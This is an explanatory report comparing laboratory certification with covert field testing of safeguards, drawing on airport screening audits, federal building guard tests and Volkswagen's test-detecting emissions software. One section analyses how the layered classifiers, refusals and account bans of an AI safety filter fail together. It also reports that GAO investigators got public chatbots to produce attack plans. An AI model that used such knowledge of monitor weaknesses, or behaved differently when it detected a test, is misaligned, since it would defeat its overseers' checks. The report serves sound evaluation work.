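# Why safeguards that pass laboratory tests fail covert field tests, and what that means for AI safety filters

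## What a laboratory certificate measures and what a covert test measures

Undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, as Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that runs the checkpoints, buys scanners only after they pass laboratory tests.

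A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful item, person or request from getting through. Two common ways to assess one are certification and covert testing. Certification is a formal finding, usually from laboratory tests, that equipment or software meets a stated standard. A covert, or unannounced, test takes place during normal operation, without the people running the safeguard knowing. Airports have used both for decades. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since applied the covert method to public AI chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, it reported that its investigators had used the chatbots to create viable attack plans.

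### Two error rates

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. Engineers often quote the detection rate instead of the miss rate; the two add up to 100%.

Anyone can reduce either of these rates to zero by ignoring the other. The table uses invented figures for a checkpoint that receives 10 bags containing a weapon and 10,000 without one.

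| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every bag | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10,000 |
| Low alarm threshold | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2,000 |
| High alarm threshold | 40% | 2% | 4 | 200 |
| Stop no bag | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

The two middle rows could describe the same machine on different days. A detector sounds an alarm when some measurement, such as density, exceeds a threshold, so a technician who lowers the threshold gets fewer misses and more false alarms from the same hardware. Consultants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw airport security before TSA existed, accounted for this in a testing protocol from the early 1990s. The protocol, published by the National Academies Press, calls for manufacturers to report how detection and false alarms vary together across the full range of thresholds.

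Weapons are rare, so nearly all alarms are false even on a good machine. At the low threshold in the table, 9 of 2,009 alarms are real. The people who answer the alarms get used to this, which can make them more likely to miss a real threat. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee and set off an alarm, which the guards ignored because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Dillon, Burns and John (2018) point out in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* that the alarms worked as designed and the failure lay in the response.

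### How a screening machine gets its certificate

GAO's *Aviation Security* (December 2019) describes the American procedure for testing screening equipment. TSA writes a detection standard for each type of machine, listing the items it must detect, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate. For explosives, the standard also gives the smallest amount that counts as a threat and the range of densities to look for. TSA keeps the figures classified. A DHS laboratory then tests the manufacturer's machine against the standard under controlled conditions.

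The manufacturer's staff deliver the machine, set it up, check that it works, train the laboratory's operators and then "walk away and await the outcome" (Baum, 2012). The FAA protocol requires a dedicated site, a standard set of bags, and live explosives of specified types and quantities, so that every machine is tested on the same task. The manufacturer may see the bags beforehand to calibrate the machine, but may not know where the explosives will be or how often they will appear, and may not change the settings once testing begins.

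All this makes for a fair comparison between machines, but it leaves a good deal out, some of it on purpose. The FAA protocol applied only to devices that detected explosives automatically, without human involvement, so the resulting rate described the machine alone. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) found that certification did not cover how staff investigate alarms or the working environment of an airport. A machine got credit for an alarm triggered by a harmless object if the same bag also contained an explosive. This fits poorly with Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which calls for certification that equipment, alone or within an integrated system, can detect explosives "under realistic air carrier operating conditions."

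The list of threats is also fixed at a point in time, so a valid certificate can refer to an old list. GAO reported in December 2019 that, as of August, the machines in American airports met detection standards that TSA had approved in 2012 or earlier, and the scanners for bottled liquids met one from 2006.

The laboratory test is no longer the only one a machine must pass. TSA also checks reliability at a second facility and then tries the machines out at selected airports before buying them in quantity. The laboratory also has an advantage over field tests because it can use real explosives, which TSA officials told GAO is not feasible in an airport. Field testers have to carry imitations, and a machine that would have caught the real thing can miss a poor imitation.

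### The chain from alarm to discovery

In a covert test, the tester poses as a passenger and tries to get a prohibited item through security. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (April 2019), an officer checks documents, passengers go through a metal detector or body scanner, bags go through an X-ray machine, and any alarm leads to a follow-up such as a pat-down or a swab for traces of explosive. GAO counts a failure by the people, the procedures or the equipment as a vulnerability. The test's single outcome, whether the tester gets through, reflects all three together.

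Not all covert tests are this broad. Two TSA offices ran covert tests at the time. One tested the whole screening system, while the other checked only whether officers followed the standard procedures, not how well the machines performed.

For the whole system the arithmetic is simple. When a passenger does carry a threat, the checkpoint finds it only if every step succeeds:

P(detection) = P(alarm) × P(correct response, given an alarm) × P(item found, given a correct response)

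Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine alarms on 90% of threats, the officer responds correctly to 60% of those alarms, and the search that follows finds the item half the time. Overall detection is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. The system misses 73% of threats even though the machine detects 90% of them and may well be certified.

If people try to smuggle 1,000 items through, the machine fails to alarm on 100, officers wrongly dismiss the alarm on another 360, and the search overlooks 270 of the rest and finds the other 270. A laboratory test of the machine covers only the first 100 of the 730 misses. A flawless machine would raise overall detection from 27% to 30%. If officers instead responded correctly to 90% of the old machine's alarms, detection would rise above 40%.

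Dillon, Burns and John built a model of this kind for TSA, with two steps, the alarm and the search that resolves it. One entry in their table of illustrative values pairs a 90% alarm rate with a pat-down that finds 30% of weapons, which again gives an overall detection rate of 27%. Adding a second detector that alarms on 99% of bombs raises that rate only to 30%. The model allows each passenger at most one pat-down, however many machines alarm, so overall detection can't exceed the pat-down's own detection rate. The real model used estimates from experts picked by TSA, and the published numbers are only examples, but this limit follows from the multiplication and would hold for any estimates. Trainers in nuclear security teach the same formula. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of slides on protecting research reactors from sabotage, gives the probability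 of detection as the probability that a sensor alarms times the probability that someone assesses the alarm correctly.

Each probability in the chain must be conditional on the steps before it. An officer's average success rate over all searches is the wrong number to use, because an officer searching after an alarm, unlike one searching at random, has a reason to look and perhaps a place to start. The last step can still fail after the earlier ones have worked. In one of the airport trials behind the 67-of-70 figure, according to Fortune (2015), the metal detector sounded but the pat-down missed the fake explosive.

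Some measurements exist for the human link, though they are old. In the 1990s the FAA put a certified baggage scanner into San Francisco airport and ran an open test with 131 trials. The National Research Council reports the results as percentages of the certification standard because the standard itself is secret. The machine alone reached 102% of the required detection rate, and the machine with its operator reached 89%, so operators dismissed about one correct alarm in eight. They also cut false alarms on ordinary luggage from 150% of the permitted rate to 5%, clearing about 29 of every 30. An airport could hardly run without the operators. A second check in series nearly always cuts false alarms and adds misses, so a laboratory test of the machine alone overstates both the detection rate and the false alarm rate of the combined system.

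### Who knows about the test

Operators in the San Francisco trial knew they were being tested, so the trial could not show how they behave when they don't expect a test. The FAA project also included a blind test, and operators lowered the detection rate in that test too.

A covert test is never completely secret. GAO found that before TSA's testers start, their managers notify the local police and the airport's Federal Security Director, TSA's senior official there. The checkpoint officers must not know, but this can be hard to ensure. Before 2016, some testers returned to the same airports so regularly that officers might have recognised them.

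An announced inspection shows only whether staff can follow the procedure properly when someone is watching. The inspector arrives on a known day, looks at maintenance records and watches staff go through the procedure. This is useful because staff who cannot follow the procedure while being watched will not follow it at other times either.

Red-team exercises are closer to a real attack, because the red team plays the attacker and chooses its own methods. But if the defenders know that an exercise is under way, their alertness is unrealistic, even though the attack may be realistic. The term is also used loosely. Press reports called the undercover airport testers of 2015 "red teams", and the National Research Council uses the term for blind tests. In AI it usually means that a developer has invited people to attack its model, often before release. A reader therefore has to check who was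 told about a red-team test to know whether it was covert.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report, are good at finding weaknesses nobody had thought of. But participants want the one attempt that works and have little reason to count the others, and the miss rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Covert testers can supply the number of attempts. In 2016, for example, TSA's inspection office ran 280 tests of a single scenario at larger airports.

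### The layers of an AI safety filter

An AI safety filter is the full set of protections around a deployed AI model. A typical filter has four layers. First, a classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, scores the user's request and may block it. Second, the company trains the main model to refuse harmful requests. Third, another classifier checks the answer before the user sees it, or while the model is still writing. Fourth, the company can warn the user, or suspend or ban the account.

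The fourth layer, like airport security, depends on a chain of steps. Software has to flag the conversation, a reviewer or an automatic rule has to judge the flag correctly, and the company has to close the account before the user gets what they came for. A weak step limits the whole layer, so a very sensitive classifier is of little use if nobody reads the conversations it flags.

Any one of the other three layers can stop a harmful request by itself, so a request gets through only if all three fail, and here the miss rates multiply. If the input classifier misses 30% of harmful requests, the model answers 40% of those, and the output classifier passes half of those answers, then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%, of harmful requests get through, even though each layer fails at least 30% of the time.

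These figures too must be conditional, which matters a great deal with AI because developers may train the layers on similar examples, and a request that one layer fails to recognise as harmful may well look harmless to the next. If the model answers 90% of what the first classifier missed, and the second classifier passes 90% of those answers, the overall miss rate is 24%. Testing each layer separately on a standard set of harmful requests would not reveal this, because most of those requests would be ones the first layer would catch. False alarms also add up across parallel layers, so three layers that each stop a different 1% of harmless requests will together stop 3% of them. That gives a company a reason to set every threshold higher.

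Airports also have parallel protection, and the checkpoint is only part of it. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, modelled 18 layers of security and concluded that together they cut the risk of a successful attack by 93%. The result held when they varied the assumed strength of the layers considerably. Although this figure is modelled rather than measured, a checkpoint that misses most test items does not imply that most plots would succeed. The same caution applies to a chatbot that gives a tester a harmful answer, because the company may act against an account only after a pattern has built up over days. A tester who stops at the first harmful answer has tested the classifiers and the refusals, but not whether the company would have closed the account.

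## What covert tests of airports and public buildings found

US agencies have covertly tested airport checkpoints since the 1970s and federal building entrances since at least 2009. The testers have often got through, in some series of tests nearly every time. The agencies keep many results secret, and the best-known result, in which testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts, became public only through a leak.

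### Airport screeners, 1978 to 1999

In 1973, after a series of hijackings, the FAA began requiring airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. Most airlines hired security companies to do the screening. To check their work, FAA agents posed as passengers and, without notice, tried to carry test objects through checkpoints in their bags or on their bodies. Some were standard objects such as guns, and the FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when its screeners missed one. Others were imitation bombs, which are harder to spot. The FAA treated those tests as training and did not issue fines for them.

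In 1978, screeners missed 13% of the test objects hidden in carry-on bags, GAO reported in June 2000. The FAA and the airlines called that rate "significant and alarming" at the time. By 1987, screeners were missing about 20%. Later figures are not public because the FAA designated its test data as sensitive in 1997.

Nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, GAO told the Senate that detection had kept falling between 1991 and 1999, and that it fell further as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might try. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder tests rather than worse screeners, but outsiders can't tell how much without the secret detection rates.

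A joint test in 1998 avoids part of this problem. The FAA and a foreign government tested screeners in both countries with the same procedures and objects, so harder objects can't explain a difference in results. The foreign screeners detected the objects at more than twice the American rate, so the Americans must have found fewer than half. GAO visited five countries, including the one in the joint test, and found that screeners there changed jobs less often than American screeners and in most cases had better pay and longer training. It had no data to show which of these differences, if any, made them better at finding weapons.

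The FAA also reported an improvement in detection that had not happened. It tracked a single detection rate that combined standard objects and imitation bombs hidden in bags. In fiscal year 1999 its agents, who chose the objects themselves, used a larger share of the kind that was easier to detect. The detection rate for each kind fell, but the combined rate rose. The real numbers are secret, so the table uses invented ones to show how this can happen.

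| | Standard objects found | Imitation bombs found | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Second year | 120 of 160 (75%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 134 of 200 (67%) |

If the agents had kept the first year's mix, the combined rate in the second year would have been 55%. GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of object. The FAA declined, saying that the Department of Transportation wanted to limit its number of goals. Comparing miss rates between years or agencies can mislead in the same way, because the testers rarely carry the same things.

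Miss rates can also change quickly. In 1998 and 1999, staff of the Department of Transportation's inspector general tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports. They succeeded in 68% of their attempts and boarded aircraft 117 times. They tested again between December 1999 and March 2000, after publishing these results, and got in a little over 30% of the time, according to GAO. The airports had improved their controls by then, but some airport workers who knew about the first round may also have been watching for a second.

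### The airport tests of 2015 and 2017

TSA took over airport checkpoints after the 2001 attacks, and the DHS inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, has tested them repeatedly since. John Roth, the inspector general in 2015, described that year's tests in *TSA*, his written testimony to a House committee (Roth, 2015). His auditors tried multiple times to get hidden items through checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and the results were consistent at every airport. Roth told the committee that the auditors hid the items in a variety of ways, NPR reported (Naylor, 2015).

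Roth wrote that the tests were meant to cover the checkpoint as a whole. The following year, in *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) wrote more specifically that the auditors wanted to know how well the body scanners' software, which marks possible threats on a generic outline of a person, worked with the officers who had to follow up. The officers' work therefore counted towards the result. But the items were probably ones that a body scanner should find, so the result may not apply to weapons in bags.

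Fishel and colleagues published the count of 67 out of 70 on 1 June 2015. The inspector general issued the final report almost four months later, so the leaked count may be preliminary. The journalists also described tests by specialist "red teams" at dozens of airports, while Roth described tests by auditors at eight. In his public testimony, Roth gave no count but called the results "disappointing and troubling". He told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. A very high miss rate is therefore easy to believe, though the exact figure is less certain.

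The inspector general's office repeated the exercise at 20 airports and reported in September 2017. Bumgardner's *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (2019) describes the purpose as testing both the checkpoint equipment and the officers. The testers carried mock knives, guns and explosives, according to Fortune (2017). The only public official document, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), is a one-page summary that mentions weaknesses in officers, equipment and procedures but gives no numerical results.

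The usual figure for 2017, a miss rate of about 80%, rests on one unnamed source cited by Kerley and Cook (2017) in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*. The source told ABC News that the checkpoints had failed more than half the time and, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called the result an improvement on 2015. Checkpoints may have improved, but the fall from 96% to roughly 80% is weak evidence of it, because the number of attempts is secret, the second round covered more airports, and the mix of items may have changed.

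The office also ran covert tests of checked baggage screening. In 2014 it reported no improvement since 2009, although TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in the meantime. In 2019 it reported that attempts to enter the secure areas of nine airports had also revealed weaknesses. Bumgardner gave no miss rate for either set of tests.

### Federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), another DHS agency, oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors to federal buildings. In 2009 GAO investigators carried the components of a homemade bomb, hidden on their bodies, past these guards at ten buildings in four cities. No guard noticed the components, as GAO reported in *Homeland Security* (2009). GAO chose the buildings by judgement from a high-risk category of buildings with more than 450 employees and many visitors.

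FPS began its own covert tests the same year. In the first results, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found the prohibited item in 18 of 53 tests.

*Federal Protective Service* (GAO, 2025) reports on GAO's second series of covert tests, after preliminary results were released in July 2024. This time, investigators packed a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a backpack, among everyday things such as loose clothing, an umbrella and a notepad. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests at 14 buildings, eleven of which were in the high-risk categories. GAO chose the buildings to vary in location, size and number of tenants, and warned that the sample does not represent federal buildings in general.

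Finding about half the items is not clear evidence of progress from ten failures out of ten, because GAO did not repeat the earlier test. Finding a baton in a backpack is a different task from finding bomb components under someone's clothes.

FPS staff recorded a larger sample of 529 covert tests in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. GAO discarded 41 of the records, some because the written description did not support the stated result. It found that guards had missed the item in about half of the remaining 488, which agrees with GAO's own tests. The overall rate is usable, but the records are poor. Staff had entered similar outcomes as a pass in one place and a fail in another, and GAO did not trust the data enough to report which items the testers had used. The rate therefore cannot be broken down to compare, for example, how often guards miss knives and pepper spray.

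Over the same four years, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items on real visitors. That count excludes the items they missed. If guards missed visitors' items as often as they missed test items, roughly another 750,000 got in. The true number could be much lower, because many prohibited items, such as pepper spray, may be legal outside the building, and visitors who don't know the rule have no reason to hide them.

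GAO has tested document checks in much the same way. For 2014, the federal health insurance marketplace approved subsidised cover for 11 of GAO's 12 fictitious applicants.

### What the figures can support

| Tests | Attempts | Sites | Miss rate | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screeners, 1978 | Not public | Not public | 13% | Official |
| Airport screeners, 1987 | Not public | Not public | About 20% | Official |
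| Federal buildings, 2009 | 10 | 10 | 100% | Official |
| Federal buildings, FPS's first tests | 53 | Not public | 66% | Official |
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 70 | 8 | 96% | Leaked |
| Airport checkpoints, 2017 | Not public | 20 | About 80% | One unnamed source |
| Federal buildings, FPS, 2020–2023 | 488 | Not public | About 50% | Official, from poor records |
| Federal buildings, GAO's second series | 27 | 14 | 48% | Official |

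Several of these samples are small, so their margins of error are wide. The attempts within a sample are also less independent than they look. In its second series, GAO ran more than one test at 12 of the 14 buildings, and testers at the same entrance may have faced the same guards, supervisor and machine. Running the 27 tests at 27 different buildings would have revealed more. Because the testers chose the sites, the results cannot be generalized to all airports or all federal buildings.

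The general finding that misses are common does hold up. Three separate offices, working in different decades and at different kinds of sites, found high miss rates, and some of the agencies' internal tests had similar results. Even after any reasonable allowance for sampling error, 67 failures in 70 tests indicate poor screening.

None of the published results includes a false alarm rate, so they can't show whether checkpoint staff are careless or have accepted more misses to keep the line moving.

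There are hardly any laboratory results to compare the older airport tests with, because the X-ray machines of the time did not detect weapons automatically. They produced an image, and the screener had to recognise any weapon in it. The tests therefore measured the screeners' performance far more than the machines'.

The body scanners of 2015 had automatic detection, but no laboratory detection rate is public for the items that the auditors carried. The leaked result implies that the checkpoints found 3 of 70 items, or about 4%. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the scanners and how much to the officers. If the scanners alarmed on 90% of the items, officers found the item after only about one alarm in 20, and the failure was almost entirely human. If officers found the item after 30% of alarms, the scanners alarmed on only about 14% of the items, and most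 of the fault lay with the equipment.

The same machine could score as well in the field as in the laboratory while the checkpoint using it missed nearly everything, so "passed in the laboratory, failed in the field" is a misleading summary of these tests.

In the 2014 audit, the inspector general found that TSA had no process for identifying why checked-baggage equipment failed a covert test. Bumgardner told Congress that TSA also could not determine independently whether the machines in airports still met the required detection standard.

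### The dispute over the testers' skill

After the 2015 leak, DHS officials implied that the tests were unrealistic because the testers were trained to get around security, The Washington Times (2015) reported. John Pistole had made a similar argument in 2013, when he ran TSA. He called covert testers "super terrorists" who knew the checkpoint procedures exactly and could hide items better than any real terrorist. Fishel and colleagues quoted the remark in their report on the leak.

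But Pistole was talking about specialist red teams, two years before the 2015 tests. Roth told the Senate that the testers were ordinary auditors with no specialised background or training in this kind of work. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, took this to mean that they were not especially skilled. Roth's account of who carried the items deserves more weight than the officials' hint, because he was responsible for the tests and repeated the point in written testimony.

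The testers still had some advantages over a random passenger. Roth's office had been running covert tests for more than a decade and had access to TSA's records, and an auditor needs no special skill to carry out a plan that someone else has drawn up with that knowledge. Auditors also don't face arrest if an officer finds the item, whereas a real smuggler does and may look nervous in the queue.

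The difficulty of a test affects the score, as the FAA's record with imitation bombs shows. But the second series of tests at federal buildings makes it hard to blame the misses on the testers' skill. Putting a baton in a backpack with some clothes and an umbrella takes little skill, and guards still missed about half of such items.

If the officials had been right about the 2015 tests, the result would have overstated how often an unskilled attacker gets through, but it would still have been a fair warning about a trained one. If Roth was right, the problem was worse, because people with little skill could beat the checkpoint.

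### What the inspectors blamed

Roth attributed the failures of 2015 to technology, procedures and human error, and added that some layers of security were "simply missing". Four years later Bumgardner, a senior official in the same office, said that in the covert tests since 2014, officers had become complacent or failed to think critically, procedures were often vague or open to interpretation, and the equipment had limitations. The office named only human and procedural weaknesses in the tests of access to secure areas, reported in 2019.

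These findings don't give the share of misses due to each cause, and the categories overlap. When an officer misreads a vague instruction, both the officer and the person who wrote it have made a human error, so inspectors could reasonably file the miss under either heading.

In the FPS database, staff recorded "human factor" as the reason for failure more than 80% of the time and "equipment" about 1% of the time. GAO read the written descriptions and found several cases filed under "human factor" where the equipment seemed to be at fault. In others, the guard had skipped a second search, or had found the item but failed to notify anyone. FPS officials agreed that the label was too broad to be useful. The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the equipment fails.

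Some human failures began with the guards' managers. GAO blamed the ten failures of 2009 on poor training and on guards who did not follow their post orders. In one region, FPS had not given its 1,500 guards the required eight hours of training on X-ray machines and metal detectors since 2004. A guard who has never learned to read X-ray images may miss a weapon even when paying full attention.

Airport screeners in the 1990s had a similar problem, in their case because they kept leaving. Staff turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% in the year to April 1999, and at St. Louis it reached 416%. One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end. Starting pay was often $6 an hour or less, and a fast-food restaurant in the same airport could pay more. GAO considered turnover a principal cause of the misses, along with dull, repetitive work and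 too little attention to training and aptitude. This explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with the better results abroad, where turnover was lower. But GAO did not test it more directly by comparing detection at American airports with high and low turnover.

In November 2025, the inspector general's office issued a classified report on the latest airport tests, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described part of it. The investigators questioned whether TSA had relaxed a screening procedure that year by more than its scanners could make up for. If so, detection could have fallen without any machine breaking down or any officer making a mistake.

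## The same product measured in the laboratory and in use

Covert tests and laboratory tests of airport screening differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. A better design measures the same product in both settings. Testers can send a machine already in service back to the laboratory, as DHS has done with airport scanners, or take laboratory instruments into the field, as researchers have done with diesel cars.

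### Airport machines back in the laboratory

After the leaked results of 2015, DHS set up a team to address weaknesses at checkpoints. In 2015 and 2016 it took a sample of two kinds of machine from airports, including units from each manufacturer, and sent them to the DHS laboratory that tests such equipment for certification. The machines were explosives trace detectors, which analyse swabs from passengers' hands and belongings, and scanners for bottled liquids. The laboratory tested the trace detectors on explosives covering the range they are supposed to detect, and the liquid scanners on a variety of bottles and liquids.

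GAO reported in December 2019 that some units of both kinds no longer met the requirements. They detected certain explosives too rarely, gave too many false alarms, or both. One trace detector fell far below the required detection rate. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance.

This result is better evidence about the equipment than any covert test because it involved no checkpoint officer or hidden weapon. But GAO wrote only that "some" units failed, not how many, and the failing units had not necessarily all got worse. The certification laboratory certifies a whole model after testing the machine that the manufacturer submits. A unit that fails after three years at an airport may have worn out, or it may have been worse than the submitted machine when it arrived. Only a measurement of the same unit when new could show which explanation is right.

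TSA officials told GAO that daily calibration also helps keep the machines up to standard. Calibration is a much easier test than certification. For the large scanners that screen checked bags, an officer runs a kit with items of various densities through the machine and checks that the monitor displays them correctly. This confirms that the scanner can still recognise known densities, but it doesn't measure how often the scanner would detect a bomb in a packed suitcase or stop a harmless suitcase.

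Measuring a detection rate requires repeated trials. Suppose wear has cut a machine's rate from 90% to 70%. If an officer tested it with one real threat item each morning, it would still pass on seven days out of ten. With 25 trials, a tester could reject any machine that detected 19 items or fewer. That rule would catch the worn machine about 80% of the time and wrongly reject one that still detects 90% about 3% of the time.

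TSA said it had tightened its maintenance controls, but it could not tell whether they worked because it did not retest the machines afterwards. Unlike small machines, body scanners and other large installed machines are hard to send to a laboratory, and testers can't bring live explosives to them at an airport.

TSA has since adopted a policy of reviewing each type of machine every two to three years. The reviews measure parts of the detection process, such as image quality, rather than detection itself. They are more informative than calibration because a scanner with a blurred image will probably miss things, but one with a sharp image may also miss things if its software fails to recognise them. In February 2026 TSA told GAO that it had carried out such tests on body scanners and on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of a bag. GAO had not yet assessed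 the results and still considered its 2019 recommendation only partly met.

### Body scanners without their officers

GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) criticised TSA for judging the effectiveness of its body scanners from laboratory results, which left out the officers who have to resolve the alarms. TSA had sped up the scanners' introduction after an attempted attack on an airliner on 25 December 2009, and by March 2014 it had about 740 of them at almost 160 airports.

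TSA and DHS were running five kinds of test on the scanners at the time:

| Test | Place | What it assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Laboratory | The scanner's detection and false alarm rates |
| Operational | Airport | The scanner's detection, and how well it suited a working checkpoint |
| Covert | Airport | Weaknesses in the scanner, the officers and the procedures |
| Covert performance assessment | Airport | Whether officers followed procedures |
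| Checkpoint drill | Airport | Whether officers followed procedures, with training as a second aim |

Only the covert tests in the third row covered the whole process from the scanner to the search, but TSA did not base its estimate of effectiveness on them. Covert testers also concealed their test items skilfully, which the laboratory did not do. Officials at the laboratory agreed that its results were "not always predictive of actual performance".

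The false alarm rate also depended on who walked through the scanner. In the laboratory, the software gave more false alarms for overweight and obese people than for people of normal weight, and more for people wearing turbans or wigs. A laboratory rate therefore holds at an airport only if the volunteers resemble the passengers. In a hypothetical example, a scanner gives false alarms for 10% of people of normal weight and 30% of everyone else. If 80% of the volunteers are of normal weight, the false alarm rate in the laboratory will be 14%. If only 30% of an airport's passengers are of normal weight, the same scanner's rate there will be 24%.

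The scanners could count passengers and alarms, but TSA did not collect these counts centrally. The counts would have helped estimate staffing costs, but they could not have given a true error rate. When an officer searches a passenger after an alarm and finds nothing, only a tester who knows what the passenger is carrying can tell whether the scanner was wrong or the officer missed the item.

The checkpoint drills could have supplied some of the missing evidence, because the staff who ran them knew where they had hidden the inert bombs. TSA required weekly drills, but almost half of the airports with body scanners reported none on those scanners in the two years to February 2013. Among the airports that did run drills, the number ranged from 1 to 8,645. About four-fifths of the drills with items hidden on the body used metal detectors instead of body scanners.

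TSA's response to GAO was mixed. GAO later recorded that TSA cancelled the drills in May 2014 because they took a lot of resources and did not produce meaningful data. In December 2016, TSA decided that collecting false alarm rates from working airports was not feasible because of the cost and the difficulty of the method. But it did include officers' performance when it tested the next generation of body scanners at airports.

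### Diesel cars on rollers and on the road

Carmakers in the United States can't sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified its emissions. For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place, while a driver follows a published speed profile called a driving cycle. The main American cycle starts with a cold engine and continues with a stabilised phase. After a ten-minute pause, the first phase is repeated with a warm engine. Instruments measure the exhaust, and a weighted average of the phases gives the emissions per kilometre. Every model is tested on the same cycle, just as airport scanners are tested on a standard set of bags.

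Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars on European roads emitted on average four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful air pollutants. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then paid West Virginia University to test diesels in the United States, where the limits were stricter. The award was only about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

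For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three vehicles on set routes in California with a portable emissions measurement system on board. The system measures the concentration of each gas in the exhaust and the rate at which exhaust leaves the tailpipe. Multiplying the two gives the mass of the gas emitted each second, and dividing the total mass by the length of the trip gives grams per kilometre. The team also had two of the vehicles tested on rollers at California's certification laboratory. The limit for NOx was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

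| NOx in grams per kilometre | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification cycle on rollers | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Thompson and colleagues found that vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Depending on the route, A emitted roughly 28 to 68 times as much on the road as it did in the laboratory, and B roughly 21 to 51 times as much.

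The team could rule out most of the ordinary explanations. A scan of the engine computers showed no faults, and all three vehicles had covered less than 15,000 miles, too few for much wear. The road trips began with warm engines, which should have made them cleaner than a laboratory cycle that includes a cold start. When the team tested vehicle B on the rollers with both sets of equipment, the portable instrument measured 0.015 grams per kilometre and the laboratory's equipment measured 0.018, so the portable instrument was not overstating emissions. Vehicle A emitted more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but this at most roughly doubled the result.

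Vehicle C, from a different manufacturer, stayed fairly close to the limit on three of its four routes, so a diesel can drive in ordinary traffic without emitting 20 times the limit. In the hills, however, Vehicle C emitted about ten times the limit. The certification cycle simulates a flat road, so a vehicle can pass it and still emit too much on a long climb.

The laboratory also tested A and B on a more aggressive published cycle, with higher speeds and harder acceleration. When their soot filters were not cleaning themselves, A emitted about 0.07 grams of NOx per kilometre and B about 0.001. In ordinary highway driving under the same condition, A emitted 0.41 and B 0.34. If unrealistic driving in the certification test had been the main cause of the gap between laboratory and road emissions, the aggressive cycle should have closed much more of it.

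The team suggested that vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the manufacturer might be economising on the urea solution that breaks down NOx, but it did not accuse anyone of cheating. It took the clean laboratory results as further evidence that the two cars were working as intended, and warned that three vehicles were too few to support general conclusions. Its report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified vehicles A and B as Volkswagens.

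### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen described how it had cheated. In 2006, supervisors realised that the company's engineers could not design a diesel engine that both met the coming American emissions limits and attracted enough customers. They had the engineers write software that recognised the standard driving cycles used in tests, which were public. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it ran with much weaker emissions controls. American law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

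Cars with the larger engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi designed, injected less urea solution on the road than in tests. This let Audi fit a smaller tank and keep more boot space, and owners could drive further between services.

The software was a detector, and it seems to have produced false alarms, mistaking ordinary driving for a test. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could withstand for long. They changed the software to start the car in road mode and switch only when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. A supervisor approved this in April 2013.

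The cheating worked for years even though American rules required carmakers to give EPA a list of every device that adjusts the emissions controls, with a justification for each (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen's staff described their emissions technology to regulators in detail but left out the software used to cheat. Disclosure rules are useful when a manufacturer is honest or careless, but they won't expose one that is prepared to lie.

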